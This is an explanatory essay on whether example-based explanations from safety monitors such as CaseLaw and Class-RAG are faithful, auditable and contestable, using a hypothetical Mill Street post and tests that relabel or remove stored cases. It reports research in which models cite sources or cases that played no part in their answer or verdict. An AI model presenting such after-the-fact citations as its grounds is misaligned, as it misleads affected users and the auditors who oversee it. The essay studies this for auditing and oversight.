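# Example-based explanations for safety monitors: can auditors check them and users contest them?

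## What is an example-based explanation, and what would auditors and users need from it?

An example-based explanation accounts for a decision by pointing to particular cases, such as earlier messages that moderators judged, instead of giving a rule or a score. Some safety monitors explain their decisions this way. A safety monitor is a system that reads the inputs, outputs or actions of people or AI models and flags or blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Examples include moderation software on social platforms and filters on chatbots.

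In a hypothetical case, a resident writes in a neighbourhood group, "Someone should pay the landlord on Mill Street a visit tonight", and the platform's monitor blocks the post. The platform could show the resident only a score, such as "unsafe, 0.91", a written reason, such as "This post encourages people to intimidate an identifiable person", or four earlier posts with the labels that moderators gave them.

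| Earlier post | Label |
|---|---|
| "Let's all go round to his house and see how brave he is" | unsafe |
| "Somebody ought to teach that letting agent a lesson" | unsafe |
| "We know where she parks, see you at six" | unsafe |
| "Can someone visit the landlord and ask about the boiler?" | safe |

Each of these earlier posts is a stored case, a past item that the monitor's operator keeps with its label and sometimes a written rationale. The stored cases that a monitor consults make up its case library. To find cases that resemble a new post, the monitor turns every item into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar items lie close together. The new post's nearest neighbours are the *k* stored cases whose embeddings are closest to its own. Here *k* is four, with three cases labelled unsafe and one labelled safe, so the post stays down if the monitor decides by majority vote.

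Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, describe a working version, CaseLaw, which they developed at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu. Each stored case holds the original post, a structured summary, an embedding of that summary, a label, a written rationale and a similarity threshold. The summary gives the post's topic and main claim and quotes the phrases most likely to carry risk word for word. For a new post, the system retrieves the 16 nearest cases from a library of 40,000. Each case casts one vote for its label if its similarity to the new post reaches that case's threshold. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human.

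CaseLaw does not use the written rationales to decide verdicts; the operator keeps them for auditing. A user who saw a cited case with its label and rationale would probably find the rationale more persuasive, even though only the case and its label helped decide the verdict.

### Where the examples come from

Cases can become part of an explanation in several ways. In a monitor like CaseLaw, the examples are the stored cases that vote on the verdict. Other monitors, such as Meta's *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), put stored cases into the prompt of a language model, which then gives the verdict. A third design compares each new item with prototypes, which are typical points or examples that each represent many training examples and can be learned or selected. With an ordinary trained model, an operator can look for the training examples responsible for a decision after it is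 made, using an influence estimate, which is a calculation of how much a training example changed the model's verdict.

The same four posts could appear on the resident's screen under any of these designs, but their connection to the verdict would differ. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) rate explanations by nearest neighbours and by prototypes as fully or partly true to the decision, depending on which examples the operator shows. They rate explanations by influence functions (the best-known influence estimates) as untrue to it, because these only approximate the model after the fact. They base the ratings on how each method works rather than on a test, and they are themselves proposing a method in which cases decide the verdict. Their comparison omits language models with stored cases in the prompt, but operators are trying this design too. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online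 Content?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models received past decisions of the Bluesky moderation service as examples.

The idea of deciding by cases is much older than these systems. Su and colleagues connect it to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 work on human problem-solving and to case-based reasoning, which Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza described in 1994 as a cycle of four steps. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) summarises the steps as retrieving the most similar past case, reusing its solution, revising that solution where it does not fit, and retaining the result for next time. A voting monitor automates the first two steps. Moderators do the other two when they correct a verdict and add the corrected case to the library. In 1999 Rich Caruana and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks by measuring similarity between the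 network's internal activations instead of between the raw inputs, and most of the methods above still do something like this.

Advocates have also long argued that people reason by analogy, so explanations by example should come naturally to them. Poché and colleagues cite user studies in which people found similar examples more convincing than other explanations. But they also point out that if a system presents two objects that are both red and round, a person may assume that colour made them similar when the model responded to shape. Microsoft's design guidance on explaining by similar examples lists the same pitfall, that the criteria for similarity may mean nothing to users. The resident of Mill Street might think the word "landlord" linked the new post to the others, when the link was a vague threat of a visit.

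Another argument for cases concerns how the model is built. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has argued that designers should build interpretable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards, and in 2022 she and colleagues named modern case-based methods as one of the field's grand challenges. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) accept this distinction but argue that a claim that a model is interpretable by design still has to be checked. Researchers had assumed that attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weight some words more than others, were inherently interpretable, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

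### Faithful and convincing explanations

An explanation is faithful if it gives what produced the verdict, whether or not it looks persuasive. Suppose the Mill Street monitor is a language model with the four earlier posts in its prompt. It blocks the new post because its training tied the phrase "pay a visit" to threats, and it would have done so with no cases in the prompt. The operator's software then prompts the model for a case that supports the verdict, and the model cites the post about going round to someone's house. This explanation is unfaithful because the cited post had no part in the decision, even though it resembles the new one and moderators labelled it unsafe.

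Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe the same thing in question answering. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer from memory, then find a retrieved document that agrees and cite it. They call this post-rationalisation. They define a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. A reader sees the same citation whether or not the document had that effect.

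Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its decision, since anyone who already understood that would not need the explanation. People's ratings of explanations measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg think that when a judge reads a model's prediction of reoffending together with its explanation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

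The best measurements of how often models cite material they did not use come from question answering. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (*Cited but Unused*, 2026) took a value that appeared both in a model's answer and in the retrieved passages, typically a date, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original value had answered from memory. Across six fairly small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory. In the four larger models, at least 89% of these answers from memory still carried a citation. The usual automated check, which tests whether a passage supports the claim, did no better than chance at identifying them.

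Wallat and colleagues found higher figures with a different method. They took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources, and pasted them into other documents. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited. As they acknowledge, pasting in text also changes the information available to the model, so the 57% is better read as evidence of shallow matching than as an estimate of how many citations are unfaithful. The results of either experiment may not apply to a safety verdict with two possible outcomes.

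Two similar tests are available for safety monitors. The relabelling test changes the labels of the cited cases to see whether the verdict changes too. If the three unsafe posts are relabelled as safe, a monitor that decides by majority vote must let the Mill Street post through. If a language model still blocks it, those labels did not determine the verdict. The removal test deletes the cited cases to see whether the verdict changes.

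The removal and relabelling tests can disagree. A language model might ignore the cases' labels but respond to their hostile wording, so that removing the cases changes the verdict and relabelling them does not. In a voting monitor, relabelling the three unsafe posts can change the verdict when removing them does not. The next-nearest cases take the place of the removed posts, and if these replacements are also unsafe, the new post stays blocked, even though the removed posts decided the original verdict.

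*OmniTrace* (2026) includes a removal test on models that work with documents, audio and video. The researchers asked a model to cite its evidence, hid the cited parts, and compared the effect with hiding an equal number of parts chosen by their own tracing method. Hiding the parts chosen by the tracing method had 3.1 times as much effect for audio and 1.7 times as much for documents, but there was no difference for video. Of 120 audio responses that gave a time span as evidence, 32 had copied the sample span from the instructions.

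Such tests measure faithfulness by degree, and the result depends on how the tester intervenes. One model answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, and in 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. In about a quarter of its records, the largest model in their study gave the false value but added that the source seemed wrong. A language model that finds an obvious death threat marked "safe" might react similarly, and the relabelling test would then measure its response to a strange label more than its ordinary use of cases. Jacovi and Goldberg had already called for graded measures instead of a yes or no. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests can lead to different conclusions.

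### What reviewers, affected users and auditors need

How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on who reads it. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) draws on legal requirements to distinguish the human who oversees a system from the people its decisions affect. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds outside parties such as regulators and auditors, who may want proof that the system meets legal and ethical standards.

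A reviewer checks individual verdicts for the operator, often quickly, and has to catch the wrong ones. The danger is overreliance, or accepting a monitor's verdict when it is wrong. An explanation is useful to a reviewer if it looks worse when the verdict is worse. It can do this without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, but the highlights would not show how the model works. So if examples improved reviewers' accuracy, that would not establish that the examples produced the verdicts.

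The user whose content or request the monitor judged is concerned with one decision and wants grounds for the operator to reverse it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, note that the burden of finding the error falls on this person, who usually has no technical training. Under European law, a hosting service that removes or restricts someone's content must send that person a statement of reasons, including the grounds and the relevant facts, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its database of moderation decisions. Four similar posts could add to such a statement. The resident might reply that the visit was to deliver a petition, which makes the post more like the one about the boiler. But the resident cannot learn from the cases alone which rule the platform applied, and without the rule it is hard to argue that a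 difference between two posts matters.

An auditor is an outsider who examines the whole system, so a single verdict is useful mainly as a sample. Huang and Grote place this work under justification, the question of whether anyone should use the model at all, which experts answer largely from its track record. If a monitor decides from stored cases, the auditor also has to examine the case library. Lu and colleagues report that CaseLaw's performance depends on the accuracy, coverage, balance and freshness of its stored cases. A label that is much more common than the others can win votes for that reason alone, and a cluster of near-identical cases can multiply a single labelling mistake. Neither fault may be visible in the few cases a user sees.

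Auditors therefore need a different level of access. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits of very large platforms and search engines, provides for access to data, algorithmic systems and testing environments. It lists moderation results and guidance for outside moderators as examples of what an auditor may need. An auditor with a testing environment could run the relabelling and removal tests on thousands of verdicts.

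An explanation that suits one of these parties can fail another. The four posts might be enough for a reviewer to notice that the Mill Street post contains no explicit threat, but they give the resident no rule to argue from and show the auditor only four of perhaps 40,000 cases. A full export of the library would suit the auditor but overwhelm the resident. The written reason gives the resident something definite to dispute, but if the monitor generated it after the vote, an auditor learns nothing from it about why the post was removed. The Commission's public database has a similar limit because it holds the platforms' statements of reasons but not the moderated content. An outsider can count how often platforms rely on each ground but cannot check whether a particular post resembled the cases used against it.

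## When stored cases vote on the verdict, how much do they explain?

When a monitor decides by a vote of stored cases, its operator can name the exact cases behind each verdict, because the monitor counts nothing else. No other kind of example-based explanation is connected so directly to the decision. But neural networks first determine which stored cases resemble the new item, and that step is much harder to explain than the vote.

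### How the cases decide

Su and colleagues build their wrapper boxes from an ordinary neural classifier, such as one trained to detect toxic language. The last layer of such a network turns a long list of internal numbers into a verdict. A wrapper box replaces this layer with an older, simpler kind of classifier. It averages the previous layer's numbers over the words of the text to get the text's embedding, and the simpler classifier decides from the embeddings alone.

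They tried three simple classifiers. The nearest-neighbour version finds the five training examples closest to the new text and gives each of them one vote. The decision tree applies a few tests to the numbers in the text's embedding, such as whether a particular number exceeds 0.2, to assign the text to a "leaf", then gives it the majority label of the training examples in that leaf. The clustering version sorts the training examples into as many groups as there are labels and gives a new text the label of the group whose centre is nearest. In detecting toxic language and judging whether one sentence follows from another, all three were about as accurate as the networks they came from.

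The cases explain only the wrapper's verdicts. The wrapper and the network can disagree about a text, so if an operator blocked posts with the network but displayed the wrapper's neighbours, users would see cases that played no part in the decision.

The number of deciding cases also varies widely. The toxic-language tree applied at most three tests in a row, so it had at most eight leaves. With 6,980 training statements, that is an average of more than 870 per leaf. The clustering version put 1,800 statements in its toxic group, including 129 that people had rated benign. Those same 1,800 are the deciding cases for every statement it classifies as toxic. The operator cannot show the group's centre instead, because the centre is only a list of numbers.

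CaseLaw, the Xiaohongshu system, also decides by nearest neighbours, but first uses an extraction model called NoteCap to fill in five fields for each post: quoted evidence, core claim, topic, subtopic and type of expression (for example, "complaint"). Its input includes the post and transcripts of any speech in its videos and text in its images. Lu and colleagues trained NoteCap on 100,000 posts annotated with these fields. A separate model embeds the completed fields, and the system uses this embedding to find the 16 nearest cases.

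Each of the 16 cases then votes for its own label if its similarity to the new post reaches its threshold, and the label with the most votes wins. If two labels tie, the monitor picks the one whose voters have the higher mean similarity. If the labels are still tied, or if no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human reviewer.

Lu and colleagues set thresholds by trying different values on a separate set of posts. They weighed how many violating posts the monitor caught against how many safe posts it wrongly flagged. They gave higher thresholds to cases in which the risk is only implied, so that these cases vote only on very close matches.

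### A worked example

Suppose a monitor with CaseLaw's voting rule retrieves five cases for the Mill Street post, "Someone should pay the landlord on Mill Street a visit tonight". The similarities and thresholds here are invented.

| Case | Stored post | Label | Similarity | Threshold | Votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Let's all go round to his house and see how brave he is" | unsafe | .91 | .85 | yes |
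| 2 | "We know where she parks, see you at six" | unsafe | .88 | .90 | no |
| 3 | "Can someone visit the landlord and ask about the boiler?" | safe | .86 | .80 | yes |
| 4 | "Somebody ought to teach that letting agent a lesson" | unsafe | .83 | .80 | yes |
| 5 | "Tenants' meeting outside the letting agency at six" | safe | .80 | .85 | no |

Cases 1, 3 and 4 qualify. They vote two to one for unsafe, so the monitor blocks the post. Case 2 is the second most similar of the five but has no vote because it falls short of its .90 threshold.

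In the relabelling test, a tester changes the label of case 4 from unsafe to safe. Safe now has two votes and unsafe has one, so the verdict flips. Relabelling case 1 also flips the verdict, but relabelling case 2 has no effect because it did not vote.

The removal test gives a less tidy result, because cases 1 and 4 each cast one unsafe vote but only removing case 1 changes the verdict. When the tester deletes either one, the sixth-nearest case joins the nearest five, and we assume it fails its threshold. That leaves one unsafe vote and case 3's safe vote, and the higher mean similarity breaks the tie. If case 4 is deleted, the post stays blocked because case 1 (.91) is more similar than case 3 (.86). If case 1 is deleted instead, case 3 is more similar than case 4 (.83), so the monitor lets the post through.

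The result also depends on the assumption about the sixth case. If that case had qualified with a safe label, deleting case 4 would have flipped the verdict. Because other stored cases take the place of deleted ones, a verdict can survive many deletions. For the nearest-neighbour wrapper box on toxic language, Su and colleagues had to remove a median of 211 training examples to change a verdict, although only five vote at a time.

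Thresholds can decide a verdict too. If the operator raised the threshold of case 1 from .85 to .92, case 1 would lose its vote, case 3 would win the tie against case 4, and the post would stay up. This would happen without the operator relabeling or removing any case. A resident who saw only the posts and their labels could not tell that the threshold had changed the verdict.

In CaseLaw, relabelling is both a test and the way the operator changes policy. When the rules change, moderators search for the affected cases and relabel them, leaving the models unchanged. Lu and colleagues tried this with a policy revision that changed the labels of 10,000 of their 50,000 posts. The system's average precision and recall, measured against the revised labels, each fell by less than two percentage points. A language model that kept its old examples and labels lost about 11 points on each measure.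 This is good evidence that the labels of the stored cases control the verdicts, as the voting rule implies.

### Showing every voter or only some

If the operator shows every case that voted, the explanation is faithful by construction, because the monitor computed its verdict from those cases alone. Anyone with their labels can repeat the count. In CaseLaw, a reader also needs the similarities if the vote is tied, and the thresholds to see why a close case such as case 2 did not vote.

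The difficulty is the number of cases. Su and colleagues describe a tradeoff between performance, faithfulness and simplicity, where simplicity means few examples to read. Suppose the monitor consults *n* cases and the operator shows *m* of them.

| Cases consulted | Cases shown | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| all relevant cases | all of them | simplicity |
| all relevant cases | a few of them | faithfulness |
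| only a few | all of them | performance |

The tradeoff is steeper for some systems than for others. In early experiments with wrapper boxes, results were similar for any number of neighbours from one to nine, so using five made little difference. In Lu and colleagues' system, precision on safe posts rose from 77% with four retrieved cases to 85% with 16, and changed little after that. But sixteen posts with images and video are a lot to review for one verdict. Su and colleagues guess that three to five short posts might be manageable for a reader, and that a single scientific paper might be too much. CaseLaw's thresholds help somewhat, because a case that fails its threshold can be given less space than one that voted.

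An operator who shows only the nearest case or two to keep an explanation short can mislead the user. In one example from Su and colleagues, people had rated a statement against government services for those who cannot help themselves as harmful, but the nearest-neighbour wrapper classified it as benign. The closest training example, a very similar statement about society's obligations, was labelled "harmful", but the other neighbours outvoted it. A user who saw only that example would have seen a reason for the opposite verdict.

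Su and colleagues suggest avoiding such contradictions by showing the nearest cases whose majority label matches the verdict. The explanation is then easier to follow, but every verdict looks better supported than it was. For the Mill Street post, an operator could show cases 1 and 4, both unsafe, and leave out case 3, the request about the boiler. The decision would look unanimous to the resident, who would not see the best evidence for an innocent reading. Su and colleagues warn that users who wrongly believe an explanation is faithful may come to trust a faulty model.

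Their own measure of faithfulness, which they call completeness, partly allows this. At one point they define it as selecting all the cases that *support* the verdict, which cases 1 and 4 would satisfy. Elsewhere they require the operator to show all the cases consulted, which would include case 3. The stricter version is better for a safety monitor, since an affected user has most to gain from seeing the cases that voted against the verdict.

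### Consistency and sufficiency

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) offers two measures for stating more exactly what a partial explanation lacks. Consistency is the extent to which items given the same explanation receive the same verdict. Sufficiency is the extent to which all the items an explanation applies to receive the same verdict, including those for which the system gave a different explanation.

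Their example is a classifier for landscape photographs. It labels one photograph "savannah" and gives the explanation "contains a zebra". Consistency requires the label "savannah" for every photograph that receives this explanation. Sufficiency requires it for every photograph that contains a zebra, even if the system's explanation is a baobab tree instead.

Both measures are probabilities. Write $f(x)$ for the verdict on item $x$ and $e(x)$ for its explanation, and draw another item $x'$ at random from those the system meets in use:

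$$\text{consistency at } x = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\big)$$

$$\text{sufficiency at } x = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x) \text{ applies to } x'\big)$$

Averaging over all items gives a score for the whole system. That score depends on which items the system receives, so an explanation method may do well on one population of users and worse on another.

A nearest-neighbour classifier that shows all the cases that vote has a consistency of 1. Two posts with the same five neighbours must get the same verdict, because the classifier counts the same five labels for both. This guarantee fails if the operator shows only the nearest case, because two posts can share that case and differ in the other four.

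With CaseLaw's rule, it also fails if the operator shows the retrieved cases without saying which ones voted. A second post could retrieve the same five cases as the Mill Street post, but with case 4 at .79 and case 5 at .86. Case 4 would then miss its threshold and case 5 would reach its own, so safe would win two votes to one. The operator would show the same five cases for both posts even though the verdicts were opposite. Even listing the voters is not quite enough, because the similarities decide ties.

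Sufficiency is harder to assess because someone first has to define when a stored case applies to a new post. For a system that cites one nearest case, Dasgupta and colleagues consider two definitions. Under the first, a case applies when it is the nearest one in the library. This matches how the classifier works, but a person cannot check it without the library. The resident of Mill Street can read case 1 and agree that it is similar, but cannot rule out that the library holds a safe post that is more similar. Under the second, a case applies whenever the new post lies within a fixed distance of it. This is easier to check because it involves only the two posts and the distance between them.

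In CaseLaw, a case votes only if it reaches its threshold and is among the 16 nearest. Checking whether a case votes therefore still requires the library, even though thresholds seem to make this easier. A single case is also not enough to explain a verdict. Suppose the operator had once explained a safe verdict by citing the boiler request. That case also applies to the Mill Street post, at .86 against a threshold of .80, yet the monitor blocked the post.

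Dasgupta and colleagues give a method that lets an outsider estimate these properties from a sample of verdicts and explanations, without knowing how the monitor works. It can compare verdicts only when the same explanation appears at least twice. In one experiment, the classifier and its explanation were the same decision tree, so the true score was 1. When the tree had 2,048 leaves, the estimate took 4,300 samples to reach 0.9. The method does even worse when explanations rarely repeat. When an explainer highlighted every word of a film review, no two reviews had the same explanation, and the estimated consistency was 0, although by definition it was 1.

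Explanations that consist of many cases have the same problem. The number of ways to choose 16 cases from a library of 40,000 has 61 digits, so most posts would have a set of cases that no other post shares, and an outsider would have almost nothing to compare. Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that a larger sample does not always solve this. They construct two explainers, one with perfect scores and one with scores of 0.5, that an auditor cannot tell apart with any finite sample. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about auditors who see only single decisions with their explanations. Auditors therefore need access to the voting rule and the library to confirm that the cited cases decided the verdict.

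### Why these cases count as similar

The relabelling test changes the labels but keeps the similarity scores of .91 and .86, so it doesn't check the scores themselves. If an embedding model grouped posts by the word "landlord", regardless of whether they contained threats, the monitor would still pass, because its verdict would follow the labels of whichever cases the model had placed nearby.

This is the main objection to treating a vote as a full explanation, and it applies to nearest-neighbour methods in general. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, counts them among the transparent models, but adds that this depends on the features, the number of neighbours and the distance function. If these are complex, only the algorithm's operations remain transparent. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) calls the idea that such methods explain themselves "overly simplistic",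 because a person must also be able to understand the individual cases and their features. The features in a table of patients might be age and blood pressure, but those in an embedding are hundreds or thousands of unnamed numbers.

Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that a similarity score between texts can mix closeness of meaning, relatedness of topic, relevance to a query and word overlap. They cite Nikolaev and Padó (2023), who built sentences to a fixed pattern and found that similarity depended more on shared nouns than on shared verbs. They also cite Weller and colleagues (2024), who had retrieval models rank documents that differed only by a negation. Most of the models did no better than chance, and some did worse.

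Both weaknesses matter for moderation. The Mill Street post shares the noun "landlord" with the request about the boiler, while its connection to case 1 is an implied threat. A reply such as "Nobody should pay the landlord a visit tonight" differs from the original mainly by a negation, so the monitor might retrieve much the same cases and reach the same verdict. Newer embedding models may handle negation better than those in the studies, but an operator would have to test the model in use, because the vote doesn't show whether it does.

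Another problem with wrapper boxes is that the embedding may already contain the verdict. Su and colleagues take their embeddings from networks trained on the same labels that are later counted as votes. This training pushes toxic statements together and away from benign ones. In their toxic-language data, one cluster held 5,154 benign statements and only 26 toxic ones. A new statement that the network places in that region will have benign neighbours almost regardless of which five are closest. The monitor does decide by counting the five cases' votes, but the network largely determined the outcome when it placed the statement.

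They went further in this direction with larger language models (Llama, Mistral and Gemma). They first fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns an embedding into a score for the label. They then gave the wrapper boxes this score instead of the embedding, because results could be much worse without it. With two labels, the score amounts to a single number for how toxic a statement is. The "nearest neighbours" are then the training statements with the closest toxicity scores, which may concern quite different people and insults. Showing a user all five would be perfectly faithful to the vote, but would explain very little about why the statement was toxic.

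Su and colleagues acknowledge that people may not see why the model treats two texts as similar. They expect this problem to shrink as language models improve, and they cite work in which researchers trained image embeddings to match human judgements of similarity. They note that such training could make explanations better but verdicts worse, although the evidence they cite suggests otherwise.

### CaseLaw's extraction step

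CaseLaw's embedding model does not learn from the moderation labels, and Lu and colleagues trained NoteCap to organise content and keep evidence, not to predict a risk level. The embedding is therefore less likely to encode the verdict already. But NoteCap, a neural network, makes one judgement close to moderation before any case votes. It scores each fragment of a post by its relevance to potential risk and keeps the highest-scoring ones, typically six to eight. The rest of the post is not compared with the cases, except for what remains in the summary of the post's core claim.

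In one of the paper's examples, the verdict could depend on which fragments of a post NoteCap keeps. A woman writes that her partner slapped her during an argument in a car, and she warns others about abusive men. NoteCap classifies the post as a complaint about domestic violence and keeps several fragments, including one that begins "So, are all men". The experiment's revised policy exempts a factual account of one individual if it does not generalise to a whole gender. Even with the voting rule working correctly, the post might have been grouped with the exempt cases if NoteCap had dropped that fragment, or with attacks on men if it had kept only that fragment.

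The accuracy results point to the same dependence. Lu and colleagues compared NoteCap's fields with the raw text on a balanced set of 2,000 posts, using the same embedding model for both. With the fields, the system caught 85.2% of unsafe posts, up from 64.6% with the raw text, and recognised 88.0% of safe posts, up from 68.8%. At least 398 of the 2,000 posts must therefore have had a different outcome because the system described them differently.

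Lu and colleagues examined whether the extraction step is stable. They ran four extractors five times each on the same 5,000 posts, with the embedding model and the library fixed, and counted the posts whose set of five nearest cases changed between runs.

| Extractor | Safe posts with changed cases | Unsafe posts with changed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 22.6% | 17.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 16.8% | 12.0% |
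| GPT-6.1-sol | 11.6% | 7.6% |
| NoteCap | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the general-purpose models, between 7.6% and 22.6% of posts had different nearest cases between runs. The verdicts changed less often than these figures might suggest, because the count covers the five nearest cases before the thresholds apply. Some of the cases that changed therefore had no vote, and different cases can carry the same label. But the explanation depends on which cases are retrieved. If an operator reran the monitor after a complaint, it might retrieve different cases from those shown to the user, and the operator could not reproduce the original explanation unless the system had stored it.

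NoteCap avoids this, which helps anyone who has to check a verdict later. But stability does not explain why the retrieved cases count as similar to the post. An extractor that always ignored the second half of every post would also score 0.0%. Because the experiment repeated identical posts, it does not show whether a reworded post would retrieve the same cases.

### Can similarity be explained?

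Researchers can explain a similarity score in several ways, all of which have drawbacks. Some methods assign credit to features. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) compares a new item's distance from its nearest neighbours in each class, feature by feature, and credits the features on which the two sets differ most. This works well if the features have names, but the features of an embedding do not.

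Other methods trace a similarity score back to the words. Opitz and colleagues describe techniques that produce a grid, with one text's words along the side and the other's along the top. The number in each cell is what that pair of words contributed to the score. For the Mill Street post and case 1, such a grid might show whether "visit" and "go round" mattered more than "landlord" and "his house". In one version the numbers add up exactly to the score, but the operator has to adjust the embedding model to use it. Another version works with any existing model but only approximates its scores. Opitz and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they review is guaranteed to be faithful, and recommend treating each as a separate piece of evidence.

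The vote itself also makes such tracing harder, because techniques that follow small changes through a network need a smooth function, and a count of nearest neighbours jumps from one value to another. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) solves this by rewriting the nearest-neighbour rule as a small neural network that gives the same verdicts. An operator might combine this with a tracing method for the embedding model to trace a wrapper box's verdict back to individual words. In CaseLaw, tracing would stop at the fields, because NoteCap writes new text and these techniques cannot easily trace through that step.

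A different approach is to build embeddings that people can read. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, represent a text by its answers to yes/no questions, such as whether it mentions a place. Two texts are similar if they share many answers, and a person can see which ones. However, there can be many questions to read. The most detailed version has 13,914 and the coarsest has 213, but performance is worse with fewer questions. To shorten the reading, they replace groups of specific questions with a general one after the comparison. On their tests of text similarity, clustering and search, a middle version with 3,462 questions came close to the best performance.

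For a moderator, answers to questions like "Does the text refer to someone's home?" would be far more useful than a similarity score of .91. But Oda and colleagues compute the answers by feeding an ordinary, opaque embedding into a set of small models, one for each question. A user could see that the answer to a question about threats was "yes", but not why. Oda and colleagues also warn that if the system outputs "yes" too readily, its answers may differ from a person's. They did not test the method on moderation, where the questions would have to capture fine distinctions, such as the one between a threat and a complaint.

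More simply, CaseLaw's operator could show the resident the fields NoteCap already produces, which are in words, for the Mill Street post and the voting cases side by side. If the post's core claim read "calls on others to intimidate a landlord", the resident would know that the dispute was about the meaning of "a visit", and that the system had interpreted it as a call to intimidate before any case voted. The embedding would remain unexplained, so nobody could tell the resident why the similarity to case 1 was .91 rather than .84. At .84, case 1 would have lost its vote and the post would have stayed up.

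## Does a language model that is shown stored cases decide by them?

A language model that is shown stored cases decides by them only in part, and how far depends on the model and the verdict. In a voting monitor such as CaseLaw, the labels of the stored cases determine the outcome, because no language model classifies the post after retrieval. When a monitor puts the cases into a language model's prompt, their labels may not determine the outcome, because the model can also draw on its training and on any written policy in the prompt. The cases can also affect the model in ways that no one would expect from their labels.

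### How Class-RAG uses its cases

Class-RAG, which Chen and colleagues built at Meta, is an early monitor of this kind that screens prompts to generative AI systems. Its main library holds 7,050 prompts, about half labelled safe and half unsafe. Each comes with a short explanation that a language model (Llama-3-70b) wrote to fit the label. For a new prompt, the system retrieves the two nearest safe cases and the two nearest unsafe ones. A smaller model, which the team fine-tuned from Llama-3-8b, receives all four with their labels and explanations, then classifies the new prompt.

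A majority vote among these four cases would always be a tie, so the verdict has to come from how the model weighs them. The even split also limits what the cases can explain, because every prompt, even a harmless one, has two nearest unsafe cases. An operator who showed a blocked user only those two could do the same for every prompt the monitor allows.

The stored cases can also bear little resemblance to the prompt. One sample prompt in the paper describes a clock tower behind a building, with stray spaces in the words to imitate an attempt to evade the filter. Its two nearest unsafe cases describe old men, and its two nearest safe cases describe a dancing festival-goer and a giggling child. One of the unsafe cases has an error message instead of an explanation.

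Chen and colleagues trained the model to choose among the cases. Each training answer began with the verdict, followed by a citation of one or more of the four cases and brief reasoning. Models that reason in writing usually do so before they answer, so that the answer can build on the reasoning. Chen and colleagues reversed the order to save time, because the monitor can then stop after a single token (a word or part of a word). In use it does stop there, so the operator gets the probability of the token "unsafe" but no citation.

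An operator could let the model continue past its verdict and show users the citation, but the citation could not have contributed to the verdict because the model generates it afterward. The citation might still be accurate if the model had relied on the case it named, but the training gives little reason to expect this. Llama-3-70b also wrote the training citations, and its instructions included the correct label along with the four cases. It therefore chose cases to fit a known answer, and the smaller model learned to imitate those citations.

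One of the paper's training examples shows how loose that fit can be. The prompt describes a surgeon's steady hand guiding a scalpel through tissue, and its label is "unsafe". The cited case is an almost identical unsafe one, and the reasoning is that a surgical procedure may trigger or glorify self-harm. One of the safe cases also describes a surgeon's hand and a scalpel, with the explanation that the description is neutral and professional. Llama-3-70b could have cited that case just as easily if the label had been "safe".

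### Flipping the labels in Class-RAG's library

Chen and colleagues also ran what amounts to a relabelling test. They reversed every label in the library, removed the explanations and had the model classify the test prompts again to see whether it would follow the changes.

| Correct label of the prompt | Original verdict | Safe after the flip | Unsafe after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 39 | 8,142 |
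| safe | unsafe | 0 | 3 |
| unsafe | unsafe | 1,115 | 7,961 |

The flip changed the model's verdict to unsafe for 99.49% of the safe prompts, but to safe for only 12.29% of the unsafe prompts (1,115 of 9,076). Chen and colleagues take the result as a sign that the model follows its examples well, which is true of the safe prompts. But the model still judged the other 7,961 unsafe prompts unsafe, even though the unsafe cases most like them were now labelled "safe". If the operator had explained one of those verdicts by saying "we blocked this because it resembles two prompts that we judged unsafe", the explanation would fail the relabelling test.

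Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training, which they think left the model with a memory of unsafe content. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The model may instead tend to answer "unsafe" whenever any close case has that label. After the flip, each prompt still included two such cases, the ones previously labelled "safe". If so, the labels did affect the verdict, but the cases responsible were not the ones an operator would cite. Relabelling only the two unsafe cases, so that all four were labelled "safe", would help to separate these possibilities. A run with the original labels but without the explanations would also help, since the experiment changed both at once.

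People are most likely to ask for an explanation when a monitor has blocked them, and Class-RAG's cases explain these verdicts worst. However, the 9,076 prompts really were unsafe. Users have the best grounds for complaint when the monitor blocks a safe prompt, and the test included only three such prompts. All three stayed blocked, but three are too few to support any conclusion.

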